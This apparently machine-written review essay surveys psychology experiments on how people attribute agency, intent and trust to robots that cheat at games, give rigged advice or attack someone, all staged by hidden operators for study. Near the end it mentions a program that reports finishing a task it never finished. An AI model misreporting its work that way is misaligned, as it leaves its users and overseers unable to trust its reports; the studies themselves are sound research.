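# How a single observed AI failure changes the mind people attribute to it

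## What people attribute to a machine, and how it is measured

People who see a robot or an AI system fail often revise their view of the machine. They may decide that it is less capable than they had thought, or that it has aims of its own and they should stop using it. Psychologists study part of this as *mind perception*, the judgment that something has mental capacities, whether or not it does. The evidence comes mostly from moral psychology, which studies how people decide whom to blame and whom to protect, and from research on human-robot interaction, where experimenters stage a machine's mistakes and ask people what they think of the machine.

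Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, showed online participants two videos of a small humanoid robot named Kevin playing Battleship against a man named David. In one video, Kevin followed the rules. In the other, Kevin cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire mid-game and calling David's shot a miss. After each video, participants rated Kevin from 1 to 7 on fairness, honesty, trustworthiness, intelligence, cleverness and intentionality. The average of the first three ratings fell from 5.63 when Kevin played honestly to 2.36 when Kevin cheated. The average for intelligence and cleverness rose slightly, from 4.95 to 5.22, and intentionality rose from 4.91 to 5.29.

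A few seconds of video made Kevin look far less honest and, if anything, a little cleverer. A viewer might also have wondered whether Kevin could plan a move like that, whether it meant to cheat, whether it can feel anything, whether it is good at the game, and whether they would play against it again. These are separate questions, and an answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

### Agency and experience

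Most experiments on machine failure describe the perceived mind along two dimensions, which come from an online survey reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). *Agency* is the perceived capacity to plan, decide and control one's actions, and *experience* is the perceived capacity to feel things such as pain, fear or pleasure.

The researchers derived these two categories from surveys on their website. Visitors saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 characters, including a five-month-old baby, a frog, a family dog, God and a robot called Kismet. Each visitor chose a survey and compared all 78 possible pairs of characters. Eighteen surveys each covered one capacity. In the pain survey, for example, visitors judged which character was "more capable of experiencing physical or emotional pain", and in the planning survey, which was better able to make plans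 and work toward a goal. Six more surveys covered personal judgments, such as which character the visitor would save from destruction. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys.

Gray and colleagues then averaged each character's ratings on each capacity and looked for capacities that rose and fell together across characters. Characters rated high on hunger also scored high on fear and pain, and those rated high on self-control also scored high on morality and memory. Principal components analysis, which reduces a table of correlations to a few underlying dimensions, produced two dimensions, experience with eleven capacities and agency with seven.

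The paper reports that experience explains 88 percent of the variation and agency only 8 percent, but those shares describe the solution before rotation, a routine step that turns the axes so that each lines up with a cluster of capacities. After rotation, each dimension explains about 48 percent, calculated by squaring and summing the published loadings (the correlation of each capacity with each dimension). The split before rotation is uneven mainly because most characters that are high on one dimension are also high on the other.

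Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) reports that respondents saw God as having agency but not much experience, and the baby as having feelings but not being accountable for its actions. They also saw the robot as having more agency than experience, but much less agency than God. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) summarizes the robot's position as moderate agency and low experience.

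The distinction between agency and experience matters because they go with different moral judgments. When people judged which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). Their answers about which character would be more painful to harm correlated more with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Moral typecasting theory later built on this contrast between those who do harm and those who suffer it.

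The visitors who gave Kismet "moderate agency" never saw it do anything. They read two sentences about its social abilities and compared it with other characters, including a frog and a seven-week-old fetus. Later researchers usually ask about one machine at a time. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) showed people twelve seconds of video of a robot and had them rate four statements from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Two were about experience (the capacity to feel pain and to feel fear) and two about agency (the capacity to plan actions and to exercise self-control). Agency scored about 2 whether the video showed the robot's face or its wiring, which is too low to call moderate. Experience scored 1.71 with the face and 1.30 with the wiring. In 2026, Banks and Li asked 46 people about AI in general and got 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience on a scale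 from 1 to 7. The scales and items differ too much to show a trend, but agency still scored higher than experience in both studies.

Low starting points also limit what a failure experiment can detect. When Gray and Wegner described an ordinary but very powerful supercomputer, people rated its capacity for experience at 1.03 on average, on a scale that begins at 1, so a failure could hardly have lowered the rating. If a study finds that people attribute no less feeling to a machine after it fails, the reason may be that they attributed almost none to begin with. The starting point depends partly on the machine's job. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that people attribute more emotional capacity to social robots than to robots in economic roles.

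Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, disputes the two-dimensional account. Malle points out that several of the original capacities belong about equally to both dimensions (consciousness loads 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency) and that the agency group mixes planning with memory and the recognition of emotions. With longer lists of capacities, Malle repeatedly found three dimensions. One, "affect", corresponds to experience. The other two divide agency into moral and mental regulation (such as holding values and deliberating) and "reality interaction" (perceiving, remembering and communicating). This distinction could matter for failures, because a robot that cheats competently might lose on moral and mental regulation and gain on reality interaction, and a single agency score would average out the two changes.

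The items that make up the score also vary from study to study, so two papers that both report "agency" may not have measured quite the same thing. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* presented 18 capacities as statements, such as "George can make plans", and asked about the capacity for pain separately. Three factors emerged in the first experiment. The paper then forced the analysis to two, which put five items under agency and thirteen under experience.

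### Intent, trustworthiness and reliance

*Perceived intent* is the judgment that a particular act was done on purpose. It differs from agency, which is a standing capacity, so people can attribute agency to a machine and still call its act an accident. Swiderska and Küster (2020) measured the two separately in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*. Participants read about an old man who trips and a caregiver robot that either attacks him or fails to support him. They rated the robot's agency on items such as planning, remembering and telling right from wrong, and rated the act on a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional).

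The readers rated the attack 2.86 and the missed catch 2.40, and the two ratings did not differ reliably. Both fall on the accidental side of the scale, even though the researchers had written the attack as intentional harm. In a second experiment, which used pictures, a robot that attacked the man with a club scored 5.89 for intent, well above a robot that reached out to help, but the agency ratings of the two did not differ reliably. An experimenter's label for an act is therefore a poor guide to what participants thought of it. Ratings on an unexplained term can also be a poor guide. Ullman and colleagues had viewers rate Kevin on "intentionality" without explaining the word, and acknowledged that the item may have confused the viewers.

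Trust needs similar care. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, published in 2025, define it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable and act on an agent's decisions, in pursuit of some benefit and in the face of risk. *Trustworthiness* is what the person sees in the agent that supports such a decision. Kox and colleagues divide it, following a widely used model, into three judgments:

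- ability: whether the agent has the skills and knowledge the task demands
- benevolence: whether its priorities match those of the person who depends on it
- integrity: whether it keeps to principles that the person finds acceptable.

Although people do answer these questions about machines, some researchers object to the last two words because it is debatable whether a machine intends anything. These researchers prefer the terms "process" and "purpose".

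By this division, the "trustworthiness" score that fell sharply when Kevin cheated mostly measured integrity. It did not measure skill, and the intelligence rating, the closest measure of ability, held up.

*Reliance* is what people do with a system, such as following its advice or handing it a task. It does not always match trust. An employee may distrust a program but use it every day because the employer requires it, and someone who reports full confidence in a program may never have depended on it. The Battleship viewers had no stake in how Kevin performed.

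### What the machine does wrong

Experimenters have staged very different events as failures. In a *competence failure*, the machine does a task incorrectly but gives no sign of a harmful aim, as when a robot scout overlooks a threat. In a *norm violation*, it breaks a social or moral rule by cheating, insulting or attacking. Kevin's cheating was a norm violation, though it was quite effective as play. Unpredictable behavior can be neither, since a robot may respond differently each time to the same request without breaking a rule or failing at the task.

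Harm complicates the classification of failures because it describes the result. In Swiderska and Küster's experiment, a caregiver robot that fails to catch an old man commits "accidental harm", but a researcher interested in trust would call the same event a competence failure. Deliberate harm is an equally broad category. Kox and colleagues had participants follow a robot or a virtual human through a simulated military mission until they ran into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The second explanation makes the danger a deliberate choice, but accepting a risk to save time is very different from swinging a club at someone. The experiment also shows that the kind of failure can depend heavily on the explanation given afterward.

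### What a clean test requires

To measure how one failure changes a person's opinion, a researcher has to know what the opinion would have been without it. The researcher can take ratings before and after the failure, or give a matched group the same encounter without the failure and compare the two groups' ratings.

Before-and-after ratings alone are risky because opinions also move for other reasons. Banks and Li let people chat with an AI companion for fifteen minutes and staged no failure. Agency ratings still rose, by 0.22 points on average among people who had read a mechanical description of the companion and by 0.52 among those who had read a description that gave it a mind. The sample was small and the drift may be noise, but without a comparison group a researcher could mistake such a drift for the effect of an error. The two ratings also had different objects, AI in general before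 the chat and this one companion after it. The strongest design combines both methods and subtracts one change from the other:

effect of the failure = (after − before, with the failure) − (after − before, without it)

Even this requires that the two encounters differ in nothing else. Swiderska and Küster first compared a robot that attacks with one that fails to help, so they had no well-behaved robot to measure either against. In the picture experiment, they added a helpful robot and an unresponsive one. But the helpful robot is coming to a man's rescue, and the unresponsive one stands by while he falls, so neither picture shows an ordinary situation. The club introduced another difference. Participants rated the robot that held it as more active, and the researchers suspected that the weapon drew attention away from the robot's inner states.

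A rock-paper-scissors experiment at Yale in 2010 had a more straightforward baseline. Hart, one of its designers, recounts in *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* that the robot played 20 rounds with a control group and cheated on three rounds with another group. The comparison is fair, but it tests the effect of three cheats rather than one. Ullman and colleagues limited Kevin to a single cheat and showed every viewer both videos, which cancels out differences between people. The drawback is that half the viewers rated the honest Kevin after seeing the dishonest one.

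Most studies of machine failure use a simpler method. They randomly assign people to read one of several short stories or watch one of several clips, then compare the groups' average ratings. With random assignment, a gap in ratings can be attributed to a single detail if the groups are large enough and only that detail differs. Stories also cost little to produce and can describe events that no ethics board would let a robot carry out on a real person.

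Written scenarios do not capture anyone changing their mind. A reader who first meets a robot in the paragraph where it attacks somebody had no earlier opinion of it. If we say that the attack "lowered" the robot's perceived agency, we are inferring a change from a difference between different readers. Readers also have to imagine what the robot is like, a problem that led Swiderska and Küster to switch to pictures, and they have nothing to lose if it fails again.

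Some evidence suggests that the setting matters. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports that how experimenters framed a robot and how it behaved influenced mind perception in virtual environments but not in real-world ones. In AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), researchers who used written scenarios to study robot deception said the work needs to move on to experiments closer to real-life reactions. Differences between groups that read different stories are best read as evidence about the direction of a judgment, because their size may not carry over to someone who has worked with the machine for a year.

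### Why the answers depend on how one asks

The same person can describe a machine as if it had a mind, deny on a questionnaire that it has one, and then treat it in a way that fits neither. In *How people anthropomorphize robots*, Fussell, Kiesler and colleagues (2008) gave participants the transcript of a health interview conducted by a robot or a human. The interviewer was polite in one version and rude in another. Participants summarized the exchange in their own words and marked which adjectives were true of the interviewer. Later they answered a survey on whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings. There was plenty of human-like description in the summaries and adjectives, but very little in the survey answers.

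One explanation is that people hold a belief they are embarrassed to admit. Another, which seems at least as good, is that the tasks were different. "The interviewer was rude" sums up what happened in one conversation, while whether robots have feelings is a question about what robots are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an *intentional stance*, in which people ascribe beliefs and desires to a thing because doing so helps them predict it. Datteri (2025) stresses in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that taking this stance does not commit anyone to thinking the beliefs exist, and adds that few studies of human-robot interaction have set out to ask people whether they think the beliefs exist.

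Each method has its own weakness. An open question avoids suggesting answers to people. In the chatbot experiment of *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, users wrote at least three sentences on their impression of the chatbot, and the question did not mention minds. But people may leave out what they were never asked about, and someone has to code the answers. When Banks and Li coded free descriptions for signs of a mind, their two groups looked the same, partly because many participants said they could not yet judge. Answers to a multiple-choice question at the end of the session suggested a difference. Rating scales are easier to compare across studies, but they make people take positions they may never have held before, such as on whether a robot can feel hunger.

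Behavior is also an ambiguous measure of whether people see a mind in a machine. People can follow social scripts with a machine, such as being polite to it, without thinking it has a mind. Banks and Li also cite tests in which people predicted a robot's actions as if it had a mind but did not attribute one to it in explicit ratings. *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviews 155 studies and traces conflicting findings to the field's mix of self-reports with non-verbal behavior or brain data. Two sound experiments on the same kind of failure can therefore reach opposite results.

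## Why unpredictable or cheating machines seem more like agents

The owner of a car that starts every morning has no reason to wonder what it wants, but may begin to talk as though it had a will of its own if it stalls on starting or lurches forward under braking. Waytz (2010) uses this example in *Causes and consequences of mind perception* to argue that intentions, desires and feelings best explain the behavior of things that act independently, so people use them to explain a thing that stops doing what they expect.

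On this view, a machine can seem more like an agent because something has gone wrong with it. Researchers have tested the idea with gadgets and robots that behave erratically, and other experiments have had robots cheat at simple games. The results mostly agree, but several explanations could account for them.

### Unpredictability and the need to explain

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) carried out the main tests in *Making sense by making sentient*. They started from *effectance motivation*, the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. If seeing a machine as having a mind helps satisfy that desire, people should do it more when the machine is hard to predict and when they have more to gain from predicting it. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes five studies that tested these predictions.

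In one survey, people who reported more computer malfunctions also attributed more mind to their computers. But the survey cannot show which came first. Someone who already thinks of a computer as stubborn may notice more of its failures or remember them better.

Three other studies dealt with that problem by varying the machine's behavior. In all three, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that worked unpredictably than to ones that worked predictably. Brain scans also showed more activity in regions people use to think about other people's mental states. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* quotes Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers, who took the scans to suggest that perceiving a mind in such a thing "may not be mere metaphor". The scans seem weaker evidence than that, because people can take the intentional stance toward an alarm clock without believing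 that it wants anything.

In the remaining study, everyone watched videos of a robot, and the researchers paid one group to predict what it would do. That group rated the robot as more human-like. The payment didn't change the robot, so wanting to predict its behavior seems to have been enough to raise the ratings.

Waytz's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Other experiments in the review point the same way. In one, people described marbles that were moved by an electromagnet. People who had no control over the magnet wrote as if the marbles had intentions significantly more often than people who controlled it, who rarely did. In another, people who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot saw it as more human-like than people who expected a predictable one did.

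Waytz suggests that seeing a mind in a machine makes it easier to deal with because an intention can tie scattered events into a pattern, and knowing what something wants helps people guess what it will do. People also know their own minds better than almost anything else, so they reason from themselves when they know little about something. Harris (2020) applies the idea to malfunctions: people who attribute a fault to the machine's mind keep a sense of control because they feel able to predict what it will do next.

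In a further experiment by Waytz and colleagues, participants watched short films of a puppy, some moving shapes, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively. Afterward they felt better able to understand and predict the two they had humanized. Unpredictability can therefore lead people to see a mind in something, and seeing a mind can make it feel more predictable. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* also points out this two-way relationship. However, the experiment did not test whether participants' predictions were correct, and Waytz says it is unclear whether people gain any real mastery this way. Someone who decides that a program "gets confused when it's rushed" may feel better prepared for its next error without being any better at predicting it.

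These studies do not show whether people attribute more agency, more experience or both. Waytz groups beliefs, desires, thoughts, feelings and intentions together as human-like mental states, which mixes agency with experience. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* describes how the effect could begin with agency. A robot that moves out of step with a person should seem more autonomous, and because autonomy is typical of humans, people should then more readily attribute other human traits to the robot. The stakes may matter too. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, people are more likely to humanize a thing when its uncertainty makes them anxious and when predicting it seems important. By that reasoning, they should see more of a mind in an AI system whose errors could harm them than in one they are only trying out.

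### When one wrong answer looks deliberate

A single failure gives people much less evidence than the repeated misbehavior of an erratic gadget. *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025) came close to testing a single failure. Its 48 participants bet chocolate coins on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. A small robot that looked like a desk lamp acted as the dealer and played against the participant, and a second one pressed a button to recommend a card. For half the participants, the adviser was right in all ten rounds. For the others, it was wrong only in the last round, which was double or nothing, so they lost everything they had won.

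The interviewers asked open questions, such as what participants thought of the robots, and did not mention cheating. Of the 24 people who got the wrong tip, 18 talked about the robots' intentions. Sixteen said the adviser had worked with the dealer to deceive them, and two called the tip a simple mistake. None of the 24 who got only good advice brought up intentions.

Sixteen out of 24 is a striking number for two lamps that cannot speak, but the wrong tip was not the only change. After the final round, the robots also turned toward each other and performed their winning gesture together, which one participant described as celebrating the loss. A third group, given the wrong tip without the celebration, would have shown how many people saw a plot in the error alone. The researchers point to a model of robots' social influence in *RoSI* (Erel, Vázquez and colleagues, 2024) that gives most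 weight to violated expectations and to whether people feel they belong, both of which the celebration would affect.

Participants also saw the adviser as less competent, although they thought it had carried out a successful scam. Heimann Saadon and colleagues suggest that the sense of betrayal outweighed any admiration. A simpler explanation may be that the adviser's job was to find the ace and it pointed to the wrong card.

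### Robots that cheat at games

In 2010, Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati had people play rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot modeled on an infant. The game suits experiments on cheating because everyone knows the rules and both players can see who won. According to Hart, with some participants the robot announced that it had won a round it had lost or tied. With others it also changed its hand to the winning symbol. People took the announcement alone for a malfunction, but when the robot changed its hand, they thought it was cheating, became more engaged in the game and attributed more agency to it.

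In both tricks, the robot claimed a win it had not earned. The difference probably lies in what else could have caused them. A robot could announce a false win because it had misread its opponent's hand. It is harder to explain why it would change its own hand to the winning one unless it knew it had lost. The comparison is flawed, however, because changing the hand also added a movement, and movement alone can make things look alive. Albert Michotte found in the 1940s that people saw intentions even in a plain square that seemed to flee from another square.

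In their 2014 Battleship videos, Ullman and colleagues added a man who made the same illegal move as the robot; both were called Kevin. Of the 179 people whose answers they analyzed, 92 rated the robot and 87 rated the man. Cheating raised the man's rating for intentionality from 5.02 to 5.81, about twice the robot's rise of 0.38 points, though the difference between the two rises was not quite reliable (p = 0.09). People rated the man slightly less intelligent when he cheated (4.48 against 4.68) and the robot slightly more intelligent, and the difference between these two changes was reliable.

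Ullman and colleagues think that viewers compared each player with what they expected of its kind. Moving a ship is an unimpressive way for a man to cheat, but few people have seen a robot do it. If they are right, part of the robot's gain in perceived intelligence comes from novelty and might disappear once people had seen a few robots cheat.

In 2015, Litoiu, Ullman, Kim and Scassellati used rock-paper-scissors again, this time controlling for movement. Their robot changed its hand in every version of the game, whether to win, to lose, to turn a win into a tie, or to turn a loss into a tie. According to the summary in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), participants were more likely to regard the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other version, both in the short term and later. Neither the extra movement nor the broken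 rule can explain that difference, because every version had both.

Yasuda and colleagues then tested whether cheating in particular makes a robot seem more like an agent, or whether any breach of social norms has that effect. They recruited 80 people around Yale University, with an average age of 23, and divided them into four groups of 20. Each person played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot. The robot played normally in the first ten and last ten rounds. In the middle ten, it did something unusual the first two times it lost. Depending on the group, it changed its hand and claimed the win, swore, told the participant "you still suck at this game", or said that it needed to stretch its hand and did so. Stretching was the control because it is a social action that breaks no norm.

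The researchers counted the words each person spoke and worked out what share of them fell in the two unusual rounds:

| What the robot did after losing | Average share of words spoken in those two rounds |
|---|---|
| Changed its hand to win | 35% |
| Insulted the participant | 15% |
| Swore | 10% |
| Stretched its hand | 7% |

Two of the 30 rounds make up 6.7 percent of the game, so people whose robot stretched its hand spoke roughly as much in those rounds as in any others. Cheating differed reliably from stretching and swearing, but its lead over the insult was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061). Responses to cheating also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, larger than the average. Some people did most of their talking after the cheats, and others said little or nothing then.

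The number of words people say to a robot may reveal little about how much agency they see in it. Yasuda and colleagues treat talking to the robot as social engagement, and engagement as a sign that people see an agent. But cheating also gives people something to dispute. A player who has just won may object out loud if the robot claims the round, but has nothing to dispute if it swears and concedes. People also object out loud to a ticket machine that has kept their money.

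The written descriptions are better evidence. After the game, participants described the robot's behavior in their own words. Two coders who did not know each person's group judged whether participants had described the robot as an agent, and noted any mention of beliefs, intentions or desires, or of emotion. One participant complained of the "callousness" with which the robot had rigged the game. People in the cheating group described the robot as an agent more often than people in the control group did (p = 0.003), and more often mentioned its beliefs, intentions or desires. Mentions of emotion did not differ reliably between the groups, so in the terms of mind perception, cheating increased the agency people attributed to the robot but had no clear effect on the experience they attributed to it.

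Cheating drew reliably more descriptions of the robot as an agent than the control did, but not reliably more than cursing or insulting. The paper's abstract states that participants were more likely to describe the robot as an agent only if it had cheated, which is easily misread as saying that cheating also differed reliably from cursing and insulting. Those two fell in between, with more such descriptions than stretching, though not reliably more. With 20 people in a group, a comparison like this will usually detect only gaps of about 40 percentage points or more, so the experiment could have missed a sizable difference in either direction.

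The robot's lines may also have limited how much the other two groups saw it as an agent. It repeated the same curse or insult word for word, which Yasuda and colleagues admit could have made it seem more robotic the second time, whereas the cheat varied with the participant's throw. People did notice all three violations, since each drew far more visible emotion than the stretching did. The swearing and insults tended to amuse them, while the cheating brought out more anger, confusion and surprise.

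### Bad outcomes and outside agents

Cheating to win differs from the other cheats in that the human loses. Perhaps people look for an agent behind anything bad that happens to them. Morewedge tested this idea in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009). Some participants played ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Participants then judged whether their partner had been a person or a computer. They were more likely to think it was a person after an unusually unfavorable offer than after an unusually favorable one. This held even when the human partners had no money at stake, and so nothing to gain from being mean.

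In two further experiments, participants took gambles and judged whether another participant, who had no stake in the result, had influenced the gambles. They suspected interference most often after losses, although they knew that wins and losses were equally likely. This matters for Waytz's theory because a loss at even odds is no more surprising than a win. Waytz's reply is that bad outcomes call for more explanation than good ones, even when both are equally likely. This is plausible, but it stretches the theory from unpredictability to anything people want explained.

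Morewedge also asked a different question from the one in the robot studies. Participants in the ultimatum game judged whether they were dealing with a person or a computer, and a bad offer made them less likely to think it was a computer. They did not conclude that the computer was more of an agent. When a visible robot does something nasty, people might credit the robot with a mind or suspect that a person is behind it.

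In several of these experiments, that suspicion would have been correct. One of the 2010 researchers drove the robot remotely, Yasuda and colleagues controlled theirs from outside the room, and a hidden researcher triggered the two lamps' gestures. Experimenters in this field often work this way so they don't have to build a robot that can play reliably. But it means a human was timing the cheats, and participants' answers to questions about "the robot" may describe whoever they imagined was controlling it.

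### Three explanations compared

Yasuda and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why cheating makes a robot look like an agent. People may have a *cheating detector*, an evolved sensitivity to exploitation that makes them quickly attribute agency to whatever cheats them. They may have a negativity bias of the kind Morewedge described. Or they may infer a motive from a broken norm. The norm is enough to explain why a man puts an empty can in the trash, but if he drops it on the street, people have to explain it by something about him, such as that he is lazy or does not care.

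Litoiu and colleagues took their result as evidence for a cheating detector, and it fits, because the robot gains most at the player's expense when it cheats to win. The 2010 result fits less well. A robot that falsely announces a win is also taking something it has not earned, but players attributed that to a fault. A detector would need some way to tell a cheat from a fault, and the obvious way is to judge whether the robot did it on purpose. If people do that, they have already seen an intention before the detector responds, and the detector explains much less than it first seemed to. It also cannot explain the results for the erratic gadgets, because they don't cheat anyone.

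The negativity bias also fits the finding that only cheating to win raised agency, because that version left the player worst off. But losing cannot be the only cause, since players in all these games also lost rounds fairly. A robot playing at random wins about ten rounds in 30, and two cheats bring its total to about 12. If losses alone made a robot seem like an agent, the robot that stretched its hand should have seemed like one nearly as often as the robot that cheated. The false announcements of 2010 are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because a player who could still see the robot's losing hand may not have felt beaten. Waytz's paid participants also saw the robot as more human-like, although nothing bad had happened to them.

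The idea that people infer a motive from a broken norm fits the evidence better if the act must also make sense as a means to some goal than if any broken norm counts. Swearing and insults break norms, but neither reliably made the robot look more like an agent than stretching did, and violence can even lead people to see less mind in a robot. People can easily attribute a swear word to a programmer with a sense of humor, but a robot that changes its hand to the winning symbol just after a loss looks like it is trying to win.

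A rough calculation shows how much difference the goal makes. Suppose that a faulty robot changes its hand in random rounds and to a random new symbol. It would be losing in a third of those rounds, and half of the changes from there would land on the winning symbol, so one change in six would turn a loss into a win. A robot that cheats whenever it is about to lose would turn a loss into a win every time it changed its hand. The *diagnosticity* of an observation, meaning how strongly it should shift belief between two hypotheses, is the ratio of its probabilities under each:

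P(loss becomes win, if the robot cheats to win) ÷ P(loss becomes win, if it is faulty) = 1 ÷ 1/6 = 6

Two such changes give a ratio of 36, if the faults are independent. A change from a win to a loss is just as rare in a faulty robot, at one in six, but a robot that cheats to win would never make it, so the ratio is zero. Both changes are equally surprising and break the same rule, but only the change to a win is evidence of a wish to win. People do not do this arithmetic during a game, but a rough sense of it would produce the pattern that Litoiu and colleagues found. It would also explain why the false announcements looked like malfunctions, since a robot with poor eyesight would make them too.

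People saw less of an agent in the robot that threw away its wins, which counts against this account. The robot could have been letting the human win, as parents do with small children, and people who were simply looking for the motive behind a broken rule should have considered that. Their response suggests that people look harder for a mind when they are the ones who lose, as Morewedge's results would predict. So the negativity bias may determine when people start looking for an explanation, and the fit between the act and a goal may determine whether they attribute the act to a mind or a fault.

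A researcher could separate these explanations by having the robot cheat on the participant's behalf, for example as a teammate against another player. The participant would gain from the cheat and nobody would be exploiting them, so neither a negativity bias nor a cheating detector should make the robot seem more like an agent. If people infer a motive from cheating, however, the robot should still seem more like an agent, because it would plainly be trying to win. None of the four cheating experiments included such a condition. Brian Scassellati of Yale is an author of all four, so it would be useful for another laboratory to try it, preferably with more than 20 people per group and with participants older than most people around a university.

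Testing a machine that runs on its own would also help. A hidden operator can make a robot cheat at the right moment and in the right direction, which makes the act look purposeful. Real systems often fail less neatly. A program that reports finishing a task it never finished is closer to the robot that announced a false win, and players in the 2010 study thought that robot was broken.

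## When harm lowers the mind people see

In experiments by Swiderska and Küster, robots that attacked an old man never scored reliably higher on agency than robots that helped him or failed to catch him. In two of the three experiments, they scored lower. This is surprising if cheating at a game makes a robot look more like an agent, because attacking a person breaks a far more important rule and seems to show that the robot wants something.

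The experiments tested two theories that make opposite predictions about how an attack affects perceived agency. Both theories grew out of research on human wrongdoers.

### Two predictions about wrongdoers

In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) argue that people see two roles in a moral event, an agent who does good or evil and a patient who receives it. A theft, for example, needs a thief and a victim. People then keep applying these roles outside the event. Someone they have cast as an agent seems less able to suffer, and someone they have cast as a victim seems less responsible for their own acts. This is called *moral typecasting theory*.

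In one of their studies, participants imagined 14 people stepping barefoot on glass, among them Hitler, Mother Teresa, an orphan and a high school teacher. The more blame or praise participants thought a person deserved, the less pain they expected that person to feel (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation hardly changed when the researchers left out the good agents or the bad ones. By this theory, people should attribute more agency to a robot that attacks a man and to one that rescues him, but no more experience to either.

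According to the *dehumanization account*, people deny wrongdoers capacities they would grant to almost anyone else. Vaes and colleagues (2026) describe a widely used model with two forms of dehumanization. People may liken someone to an animal, denying that person civility and rationality, or to a machine, denying emotion, warmth and depth. The second form is awkward to apply to robots. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* (Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza, 2016) used a questionnaire from earlier work in which participants judged whether a human criminal seemed "mechanical and cold, like a robot". For machines, *denial of mind* is a clearer term, meaning only that people rate an agent lower on mental capacities after it behaves badly.

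Khamitov and colleagues tested the two theories in six studies of people and companies. In the first, 60 Americans read about a man named John and rated his agency from 1 to 7. His average rating was 3.35 when he spent his nights mugging people, 5.06 when he worked in retail, and 5.95 when he gave food and shelter to others. Readers also thought the mugger was less deserving of protection from harm than the retail worker.

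People saw less agency in nonviolent wrongdoers too. In another study, a man who stole his clients' investments scored 4.14 for agency, compared with 5.86 for a teacher and 3.60 for a man who tried to hijack a bus. Even a tobacco company scored lower when readers learned that its cigarettes were unusually dangerous (4.03) than when they learned the cigarettes were less dangerous than normal (4.79).

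To test whether readers had simply given lower ratings to people they disliked, the researchers invented a witty, playful vegetarian who sneaks very spicy sauce into other people's hamburgers. His agency rating also fell, and perceived harmfulness predicted the ratings while likeability did not. The test is only partly convincing, because readers disliked him anyway (they rated his likeability 2.58 out of 7) and their judgments of harmfulness and likeability were strongly correlated.

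The two groups of researchers measured different things, so these results are weaker evidence against typecasting than they appear. Gray and Wegner mostly asked how responsible or blameworthy someone was and whether the act was intentional. Khamitov and colleagues asked about seven capacities, including making plans, remembering, telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint. A reader can hold a mugger fully responsible and still doubt his self-restraint. Khamitov and colleagues accept that typecasting might still hold if "agency" means only intent and blame, though they think that is a poor definition.

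Replications have not settled the matter. FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one successful attempt, published in 2018, which confirmed that people hold an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult. The effect was large, but it concerns the difference between adults and babies, not whether people attribute more agency to wrongdoers. Xiao, in a poster for a planned replication, pointed out that the original studies were underpowered and had not fully tested the claim that good and evil have the same effect. That claim matters most for the robot experiments, which usually compare an attacker with a helper.

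### A robot that attacks an old man

Swiderska and Küster presented the same basic event first in written stories, then in pictures and then in animations. Each time, participants rated the agent from 1 to 7 on experience, agency and consciousness (being conscious of itself and of the world around it).

In the story experiment, which had 125 participants, the caregiver robot either attacked the man or failed to catch him. Readers judged the attack much more wrong than the failure to catch him (2.42 against 4.38, where 1 is extremely wrong). They also rated the attacking robot lower on agency (p = 0.011) and consciousness (p = 0.031). Ratings of experience did not differ reliably.

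This looks like denial of mind, but readers placed both events on the accidental side of the intent scale, so many of them may have thought the attacking robot was broken. A robot that attacks because of a fault has little control over its actions, so a lower agency rating would be a sensible description of a malfunction.

The story experiment also tested whether the wording mattered. Half of the stories described only what the robot did, and the other half also described its internal states. Swiderska and Küster expected that describing internal states might lead readers to see more of a mind, but it had no reliable effect on the mind ratings (p = 0.101), on perceived intent or on how wrong the act seemed. But with 125 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

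Wording may affect judgments of intent. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, people at first rated a human's actions as more intentional when the consequences were bad. After the researchers removed the mentalistic descriptions and clarified their question about responsibility, people instead attributed more intent to both humans and robots when the consequences were good. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the wording may not account for all of the reversal.

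The picture experiment, with 112 participants, compared the robot with the club to a helpful robot and an unresponsive one. Viewers rated the attack as more intentional than the rescue (5.89 against 4.71). They did not attribute reliably more agency or consciousness to the attacker, and they rated it lower on experience (2.67 against 3.39).

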